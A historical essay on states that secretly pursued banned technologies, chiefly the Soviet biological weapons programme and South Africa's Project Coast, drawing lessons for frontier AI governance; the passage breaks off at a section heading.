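# Technologies that most nations ban and one state pursues: the cases since 1971 and what they suggest about frontier AI

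## What counts as a ban, and as a state acting alone

Since the early 1970s, most governments have renounced biological and nuclear weapons and agreed to stop making gases that destroy the ozone layer, and many have made it a crime to clone a human being. Occasionally one state, or people working inside one state, pursued a banned technology anyway. Those cases are now cited in the debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), an essay on how often societies have held back from technologies, describes a common objection to slowing AI down, which is that developers who agree to wait merely leave the technology to less scrupulous ones. The historical cases are the nearest thing to evidence on whether that happens.

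The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the pattern of one government secretly building something that nearly every nation bans well, but other cases don't. Nobody has shown that any state pursued reproductive cloning, which means producing a child genetically identical to another person. Most countries have never banned gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities such as spreading more easily between mammals. This section therefore explains what counts as a ban and what it means for a state to act alone.

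### Five ways of forbidding a technology

A treaty ban is a promise between governments. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office, lists 189 states that have undertaken, under the 1972 convention, never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs other treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). A state that never joined is not bound by the ban unless the same rule has also become customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding.

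A national law applies directly to scientists, doctors and companies. France's 2004 bioethics law made reproductive cloning a crime against the human species. The penalty is thirty years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Treaties and national laws often work together. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the work the treaty bans anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

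A funding rule withdraws public money from research but leaves it legal. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 bars US federal funds from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that private money kept the research going, and that US states funded it themselves so that it would not move overseas. Someone who does this research privately breaks no rule, so it would be odd to call it defiance.

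A voluntary moratorium is a pause that researchers impose on themselves. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) distinguishes temporary moratoria from bans, which people presume to be permanent. The best-known moratorium dates from the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and worried that a modified microbe might cause cancer in people. Leading scientists stopped their own experiments, and a committee then asked colleagues worldwide to do the same. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under restrictions. The biochemist Paul Berg later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories had observed the pause universally, but he had helped to organise it and so is not a neutral witness. Waiting for a conference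 is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology.

An unwritten norm is a shared expectation that does not depend on any legal text. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024) of that year's peace prize describes one, the "nuclear taboo", which stigmatises the use of nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable. The taboo applies to using the weapons and much less to owning them. By Vermeer's count, ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. None has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

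Strictly speaking, only the treaty and the national law are bans, but how much the legal form matters is open to dispute. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it has little effect on whether arms control succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement against deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs but held back anyway. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will retaliate in kind. That seems right for weapons, but it applies poorly to cloning or embryo editing, where no government fears such retaliation. In those cases, the wording of the law and whom it covers probably matter more.

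### Four kinds of lone pursuer

A lone pursuer is a state, or a group inside one, that develops a technology most other states have renounced. The term covers four quite different situations.

A party to a treaty may violate it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives this as the best example of a government doing covertly what others regard as unethical. Such a state wants the weapon but also wants other states to keep doing without it, so it has to hide its program.

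A state may leave the treaty, as North Korea did with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Leaving can be lawful. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave under the Vienna Convention only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal gives the other parties some warning, though the departing state may already have been cheating for years.

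Other states never joined the ban and permit the work openly. Britain, for example, has licensed a heritable genetic procedure that many countries do not allow. Other governments may disapprove, but such a state has broken no promise, so the word "rogue" does not suit it.

Finally, individuals may act without their state's authorisation, as He Jiankui did in China when he created the first gene-edited babies. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a government ordered such work, tolerated it or missed it. The distinction has limited legal importance for biological weapons, because Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires member states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing them.

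The kind of pursuer determines what other states can lawfully do. When a party to a treaty cheats, the Vienna Convention lets the other parties, by unanimous agreement, suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or for everyone. This would be a real punishment in a trade agreement, but it is nearly useless in a weapons ban, because ending the treaty frees everyone to build the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto Council action. This is one reason governments turn to measures outside the treaty, such as sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel to change a state's conduct or limit its means.

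### Five questions for every case

Cases this different are comparable only if one asks the same things of each:

1. What exactly did the rule forbid?
2. Who went ahead?
3. How did others find out, and after how long?
4. What did other states do about it?
5. What did the pursuer gain?

Whether an act violates a rule can depend on the rule's wording. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically permissible because it used canisters.

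Gain is the hardest of the five to establish. A secret programme may produce a usable weapon, or only a large expense and scientists with skills they must keep secret. Gain is hard to estimate even in open, commercial cases. Korzekwa studied technologies that firms and governments had passed up, and could not say whether the incentive to pursue them was closer to ten billion dollars or a trillion, because it was unclear who would have captured the value.

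### Will somebody always do it?

One general view that bears on what to expect from these cases is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do "not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*).

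The reasoning is that neglect only delays a technology. Even if nobody funds a particular line of research, instruments and understanding improve as long as science in general advances. Eventually, either someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg says more bluntly that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it, and adds that only one individual or small group needs to want it.

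Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A ban that held forever would be an example of the second.

The conjecture does not specify when a capability will be developed, or imply that anyone will use it. It is also compatible with trying to slow particular technologies down. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising", but thinks it sensible to discourage especially dangerous lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers. Even if every dangerous technology is inevitable, a short delay can help because defences may be developed first.

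The conjecture sets no deadline, so no case since 1971 could refute it, even one with fifty-odd years of restraint. The cases can test a cruder idea, often held alongside it, that when most states forbid something, another state will soon do it.

The opposing view is that restraint is more common than people think. Maas collects examples in which governments or inventors abandoned a promising technology or never pursued it. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

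The list is impressive, but the projects on it ended for different reasons. Some cost too much or looked unworkable, and others fell to bureaucratic infighting. Maas finds real concern about risk, treaties or reputation in only a few, and those matter most for judging bans. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the version of the essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maas calls it an initial primer and says that many of the cases need further analysis. Maas is also cautious about AI, which largely lacks the features that made past restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge.

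AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if some actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back over harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. This excludes projects that were merely bad investments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

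| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the climate deliberately) | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

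These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. Korzekwa, summarising the same research, puts the cost of forgone nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. The proposed explanation is that social norms can outweigh very large rewards, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. However, none of the three cases involves a government that believed a rival was about to develop the technology first.

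AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* concludes more broadly that bans or crushing regulation have stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society moved on. Its leading example is American nuclear power. This bears on Bostrom's condition because one branch of research can stall without research in general ceasing. The two views differ on whether a stalled branch stays stalled.

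Sandberg, who takes the conjecture seriously, finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can do the work cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to do it, or when many parties have a say in the decision. No ban in Sandberg's survey was fully effective.

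### The programmes missing from the record

Any count of violations leaves out programmes that nobody discovered, which makes bans look more effective than they are. Bans also prevent some programmes because governments expect to be caught or punished. Leaving those out has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

Suppose ten governments are tempted by a forbidden weapon. Seven decide against it because of the treaty, and three build it. Inspectors expose one of the three after four years, a defector exposes another after twenty, and the third stays hidden. Historians would record two violations and an average delay of twelve years before discovery. They would not know about the seven governments the treaty deterred, and the true average delay would be longer by an unknown amount. States that publicly license the work distort the record further because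 they always appear in it.

Maas stresses that cases of restraint are often missing from the record. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but technologies that nobody built appear only in footnotes, if at all. When historians do notice one, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

The evidence for pessimism has the same problem. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that prohibitions of technology seldom last and have grown shorter as technology has sped up. He plots the length of past prohibitions against the year each began, but includes only those that have ended, so a recent prohibition can appear only if it was short. The chart would omit the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975.

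One partial remedy is to compare what happened with what well-informed people expected beforehand. President Kennedy predicted in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer compares this with the ten that have ever acquired them, and notes that dozens more could build or acquire them. The gap suggests that something held many governments back, but it does not show that the treaty did. Some had allies to protect them or never much wanted the bomb, and Kennedy may have guessed too high.

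## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1971–1992

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, promising to give up its biological weapons programme, although its leaders had just approved a huge expansion of it. The case closely fits the pattern of one state pursuing a technology that most others ban, except that the programme began in 1928, long before the ban.

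### A treaty without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty on them and presented a draft in July 1969. On 25 November, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. Leitenberg (2014) recalls in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, that hardly anyone had expected this. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work. Soviet diplomats opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States.

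That text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification, which would have let inspectors look inside laboratories and factories. A government could therefore study dangerous microbes freely as long as it stopped short of "development", which nobody had precisely defined, and no other government had a right to check whether it had.

The convention forbids making or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that disease prevention, protection or other peaceful work cannot justify, along with weapons designed to deliver them. It bans no microbe by name. Vaccine makers need live anthrax and plague bacteria, and armies may lawfully work on defences against both, so the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Such work is called dual-use because it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.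 The convention had no inspectors when it came into force in 1975, and even an inspector on site would have had to argue about whether a tank held more than a vaccine programme could need.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded

Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved the programme's expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish the motive in their 900-page history of the programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia keeps the archives closed, and most of what outsiders know comes from former scientists in the programme's civilian half, who never had the clearance to see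 how the leadership reached its decisions.

Many of those scientists think the programme grew because biologists wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state suppressed the subject until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up with the West. Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. Pasechnik had heard about the memorandum from friends but had not read it. Ovchinnikov supposedly also said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists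 he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate. The order of the decrees is consistent with this account, since a top-secret one on military biotechnology came in 1971 and one promoting civilian biotechnology followed in 1974.

Scientists could propose weapons, but the General Staff decided which ones to build, so the programme also needed a military supporter to get funded. Zilinskas identifies him as Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had overseen biological warfare at the General Staff since 1954. Many officers thought biological weapons were pointless once the country had nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas reconstructs the case Smirnov could have made to them. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic forces, and an epidemic among the survivors of a nuclear war might offset that advantage. Smirnov could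 also have pointed to China, which had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and had far more people to send there.

There is little evidence for any such war plan. Many of the interviewed scientists named China as the target, but they were repeating or guessing at what military colleagues thought. Zilinskas also consulted a two-volume study based on interviews with former Soviet planners, in which the words "biology" and "biological" never occur. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet military never had a biological weapon that could reach the continental United States. Spreading disease among American survivors may have been an argument for approving the programme, but it is hard to see how anyone could have carried it out.

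Soviet officials may also have believed that Nixon was lying about ending the American programme. A delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret institutes that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had themselves been feeding false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 a double agent told the Soviets that a covert US programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

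In their joint book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg instead concludes that it had no effect on the decision. He points out that Soviet intelligence never located an American programme and that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception. Those papers are weak evidence because they begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision. His interviews with former Soviet officials and senior scientists are better evidence. Petrovsky's visit came after the decision, so it cannot have caused it. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known the truth but may not have passed it down. Disbelief probably better explains why many people were willing to work in the programme than why their leaders ordered it.

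Zilinskas also lists the leadership's good chance of keeping the programme secret, a reason that matters for every ban in this history. Because there were no inspections, the leadership could reasonably count on secrecy for eighteen years.

### Biopreparat

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian body. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later took part in every Western visit to its sites, describes it in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) as a cover for offensive research, development and production. The cover was good because the Soviet Union had a large, genuine biotechnology industry making medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Biopreparat looked like part of that industry but reported to the 15th Directorate, the General Staff department in charge of biological weapons. Biopreparat's scientists were to genetically engineer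 microbes better suited to war than natural ones.

The defence, health and agriculture ministries ran the other parts. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Jonathan Tucker gives a similar total in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), with 47 non-military sites and five military ones.

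Estimates of the programme's staff rely heavily on Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who took the name Ken Alibek after he defected in 1992. Tucker reports his figures as about 70,000 scientists and technicians in all, including some 40,000 who worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the defence ministry and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry. Only about 9,000 of the Biopreparat staff were scientists or engineers. Other published accounts give up to 65,000 in total and 30,000 to 40,000 for Biopreparat. Alibek's three largest groups add up to 65,000, so the totals may differ only because some accounts leave out the smaller groups. None of these figures is an independent count, and many of these people also did ordinary civilian work.

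Figures for output differ much more. Leitenberg describes seven or eight standby factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Tucker writes that in 1987 the complex could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, or about ten tonnes a year. The two figures are at least a hundredfold apart, though they may describe different plants or products.

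Few people in the Soviet government knew the programme's purpose. Zilinskas reports that it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, were legal to possess. The secrecy also undermined deterrence, since other states could not be deterred by weapons they did not know about.

### Sverdlovsk

The first strong outside evidence of the programme came from an accident in early April 1979 at a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) that produced anthrax spores. Someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the machinery then ran for several hours. Spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes, and most of the exposed workers died within a week.

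The Sverdlovsk victims had inhaled anthrax, but Soviet officials said they had eaten contaminated meat. The explanation had some plausibility because livestock get anthrax, but people who catch it from animals nearly always get it through the skin. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and the death toll is still uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses estimated about 105 deaths.

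A later field study refuted the official story by tracing where the victims had been. It found that people fell ill up to 4 kilometres downwind of the plant and animals up to 50 kilometres, according to *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever shops sold it. Russian pathologists had preserved tissue from some of the dead, and Sahl and colleagues recovered the anthrax genome from two of them. They found no trace of genetic engineering. This was only one strain from one plant, but the result agrees with Leitenberg's finding that the weapons in the Soviet stockpile still contained unmodified microbes in 1990.

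None of this proof was available in 1979. Western governments were suspicious, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Kelly notes that no concerted international response followed. The Soviet government was still defending that story ten years later. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers that show officials arguing about it. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that any exchange of information with the Americans would contradict everything the country had said before. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

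### What satellites could not see

Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence on the programme as thin before 1972, meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Some of it was useful, however. Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an impressive file of reasons to suspect a breach. Satellite photographs later helped the visiting teams plan their trips.

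The photographs and intercepted messages had not established what the sites were for, and whether an activity breaches this treaty depends on its purpose. Unlike a missile silo, which is visible from orbit and has only one use, a fermentation plant may be making animal feed. All the sites that Western teams later visited in Russia could have served peaceful purposes. The agencies had also not understood how large the programme was or how far it had moved into genetic engineering.

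In late October 1989 Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organisation from the inside. Kelly credits him with the first evidence credible enough to get the attention of heads of government. Alibek defected in 1992. He had seen more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, and had been on the Soviet side during the first Western visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

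Discovery took about eighteen years from the decision, or fourteen from the treaty's entry into force, and it depended on a senior insider defecting. Relying on defectors is a slow and unreliable way to enforce a ban. The programme's size was a strength, but it also increased the risk of exposure, because every additional institute needed a director who knew what it did and might defect.

### Protest in private

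Britain and the United States kept the news to themselves at first. President Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not raise it. On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint formal diplomatic protest. Leitenberg places this in mid-March, but Hoffman's documents include notes taken by the Soviet official who received the protest and a 15 May letter to Gorbachev about the programme.

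The letter came from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry. Hoffman finds it highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their own president, as well as to foreigners. Gorbachev still learned enough from it to know of the illegal programme, and Leitenberg regards it as certain from the Politburo papers that he knew while denying it to Bush, Margaret Thatcher and James Baker, the US secretary of state.

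Baker raised the matter with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine with only interpreters present, and gave him a summary of what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze replied that he did not think it could be so but would check. Officials then drafted an answer for him, and on 1 August 1990 his talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." By Leitenberg's account, the Politburo had been discussing since 1986 how to destroy the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme, and the destruction had begun in late 1989. The denial was at best true only of bombs, although the Americans had asked about laboratories and factories.

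Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to shut the programme down. They failed, but they got an invitation to inspect sites, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well.

While diplomats spent months negotiating the terms of the visit, the institutes cleaned up and rehearsed cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials said parts of the main building were under quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, and their superiors promptly contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they had found nothing that Kelly would call a smoking gun.

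The Soviet side also asked for return visits, which worked to its advantage. A Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991, saw the derelict remains of the pre-1969 programme and announced that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly considers agreeing to reciprocal visits the first step in the loss of Western confidence, because an inquiry into one country's breach began to look like an argument between equals. He concedes that agreeing to them probably kept the process going.

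### The Trilateral Statement

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month. Under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia publicly admitted in 1992 that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year. In April he ordered it to end. He had also promised to dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts.

Further defectors persuaded Britain and the United States that work was still going on. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign a Trilateral Statement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Leitenberg reads the statement as also promising access to the defence ministry's laboratories. Kelly describes how talks soon stalled over the procedure for visiting those laboratories, and no Western team ever visited one.

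The process began with an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. British and American observers attended it in November 1992. They ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong.

In October 1993 and January 1994 the teams visited four sites, three of them new and one, Obolensk, for the second time. At the three new sites they saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including production halls built to withstand attack and space for munitions-filling lines. But the agreement allowed only four sites in a round, and two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russian hosts defined a "site" by its legal owner, so inspecting an organisation next door would have counted as a visit to another site.

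When the Russians took their turn to inspect in early 1994, they chose two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The company was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the inspectors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer, but they turned the American drug industry against inspections, and he considers this one reason the United States rejected a verification protocol for the convention in 2001.

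At meetings in London and Moscow in 1994, Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their former weapons programmes. Russia at first gave nothing in return, then gave a presentation that fell well short. The negotiators also worked on "Rules of the Road" that would limit each visit to two days. The last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state, which nobody answered.

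Leitenberg blames the failure of the talks on Russia's negotiators and on Yeltsin's loss of interest. Kelly spreads the blame more widely, citing a lack of collective resolve. The unanswered letter supports Kelly, but the two accounts are compatible. Russia's military had something to protect, and it only had to hold out longer than governments that had many other matters to discuss with Moscow.

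### Aid instead of sanctions

Neither Kelly nor Leitenberg describes a debate over sanctions, so one has to infer why nobody imposed them. In 1990 and 1991 Western leaders needed Gorbachev's agreement on German reunification and on deep cuts in other arms. He was also losing control at home, and his fall would most likely have benefited the hardliners and generals who most wanted to keep the programme. A public accusation or an embargo could have endangered those agreements and helped the programme's supporters. Kelly says the political turmoil moderated the pressure the two governments could apply. In the mid-1990s Western governments gave priority to disputes with Russia that looked easier to settle. The convention's own remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could veto any action.

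After 1991, thousands of weapons specialists went unpaid, and Western officials feared that other governments would hire them. Iran reportedly offered up to $5,000 a month to people whose official salaries averaged about $100. Economic sanctions on Russia would have made such offers more tempting.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and others therefore paid the scientists to do other work. They worked mainly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which had spent nearly $190 million by early 1999 and gave former weapons scientists research grants of $400 to $700 a month. The centre at first concentrated on nuclear and missile experts, and in 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved people from the biological programme. Some members of Congress objected that joint research would help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Supporters answered that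 Russia would study dangerous microbes anyway, and that working alongside its scientists was the best way to see what they were doing.

Leitenberg judges the aid favourably. He writes that it gave Westerners access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and assurance that the sites had turned to legitimate work, and that almost no weapons expertise or material spread to other countries. Tucker, writing during Russia's financial crisis, was more worried and reported that at least five scientists had gone to Iran. But he too observed that the predicted exodus had not happened, partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families and live abroad, so the grants do not fully explain it.

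Kelly raises a more serious doubt, that the aid programmes seldom revealed much about past weapons work and that many senior directors who had taken part in it still ran their institutes. Laboratories that had converted had often done so more because their budgets collapsed than because of arms control. The money also went to the part of the programme that was already opening up, while the military institutes stayed shut. Washington did eventually use the aid to put pressure on Russia, but the laboratories remained closed. Rissanen (2002) reports in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that in April 2002 the US administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, which hampered the Defense Department's assistance.

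### What the Soviet Union got for it

By 1990, according to Leitenberg, Soviet scientists had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them. The military could spray them from medium-range bombers or drop them in clusters of small bombs. These weapons could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that engineers never completed or tested an intercontinental missile for delivering plague or smallpox, though stories of such missiles have circulated widely.

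The expansion was meant to produce a new class of genetically engineered weapons, but after nearly two decades none had entered the stockpile. The state had paid for tens of thousands of staff and dozens of sites, yet the weapons it could have used were biologically the same kind it had before 1972. It did gain a large capacity to produce more of them at short notice, which could have had terrible consequences in a long war. It gained no known political advantage, because it could not admit to having the weapons. Soviet molecular biologists probably benefited most, if Ovchinnikov's aim really was to get their field funded.

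Cheating on such a ban can do harm even when the results are disappointing. The Soviet programme killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in peacetime, and it was still improving when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Three closed laboratories

The defence ministry's three main biological institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg, have never admitted foreign inspectors. Kelly judged that Biopreparat was at the edge of the programme, so all the visits and aid left the military core unexamined.

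Outsiders do not know what the three institutes have done since 1992, or whether they kept their Soviet-era strains and production records, though Zilinskas thinks it reasonable to assume they did. No one outside Russia has seen a plan for using the weapons. Under Vladimir Putin, the government went back on Yeltsin's admission and now maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

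Leitenberg and Zilinskas found it ominous that Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the technologies of the future in a February 2012 article, and that his defence minister promised to pursue those technologies. A phrase in a newspaper article is weak evidence of a programme. Russia's restrictions on access to its military laboratories are ambiguous too, since many countries have similar ones, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas allowed in their book that the situation might be better than people fear. But the Soviet breach is proven and Russia has never given a full account of it, so Russia has a weaker claim than most countries to the benefit of the doubt. Kelly doubted in 2002 that any inspection procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. He thought only a complete admission by Russia could.

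## Biological weapons since 1981: South Africa, Iraq and today's accusations

Outsiders know much more about South Africa's and Iraq's biological weapons than about Russia's. A change of government opened South Africa's files, and defeat in war forced Iraq to admit UN inspectors. David Kelly, who had visited the Biopreparat sites, led the first biological team in Iraq. South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly broke it. Iraq is a less clear case of a state breaking the convention because it had signed but did not ratify until 1991, after losing the Gulf War.

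### Project Coast

South Africa's defence minister approved a chemical and biological weapons programme, code-named Project Coast, in late 1981. Officers later said they had feared a chemical attack. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) reports that troops fighting in Angola had captured Cuban vehicles with air filters, gas masks and nerve-gas antidotes. The Cubans could also have carried this equipment because they feared being gassed themselves. The army also wanted ways to control crowds other than shooting, after police had shot schoolchildren dead in Soweto in 1976.

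The South African army sent Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, abroad to learn how other countries organised chemical and biological weapons work. He reported that civilian front companies did the offensive research and secret military laboratories turned the results into weapons. His report was wrong about the West but roughly right about the Soviet Union, and the army based the design of its programme on it. In 1982 it opened two laboratories that posed as private firms, Delta G Scientific for chemistry and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology.

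The UN had imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, and front companies were a good way to evade it. They could buy substances that a military unit could not, pay more than the army did and keep their scientists in touch with colleagues abroad. Basson also recruited foreigners who laundered money through their own accounts. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, part of South Africa's official inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, describes links with sanctions-busters and concludes that the programme could not have existed without some foreign help. The programme was also small, with 120 employees at Delta G and about 43 technical professionals at Roodeplaat, so it needed little that an embargo could stop.

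Most of what Project Coast made in bulk fell outside the Biological Weapons Convention. It produced 20 tons of CR, a powerful tear gas, and about a tonne each of ecstasy and the sedative methaqualone, supposedly for subduing crowds. Roodeplaat's work clearly breached the convention. Schalk van Rensburg, a scientist there, testified that 66 per cent of the 163 military projects on one list concerned potentially lethal toxins, and only 6 per cent of those dealt with treating or neutralising them. A 1989 "sales list" included anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum in milk. Roodeplaat's head of military research, who wrote the list, said Basson had asked him to give toxins to several men he knew only by code names, three of whom turned out to be police officers. Gould and Folb found no evidence of large-scale biological production, but Roodeplaat held enough cholera and other bacteria to start epidemics.

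The South African state got little from the program except poisons suitable for murdering its opponents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the research "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive" and found that several participants had enriched themselves. The supervising committee met about once a year, mainly to approve the budget. Witnesses said that only Basson knew the details. That may be true, but Gould and Folb point out that this account also suits his superiors.

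### How Project Coast ended and came to light

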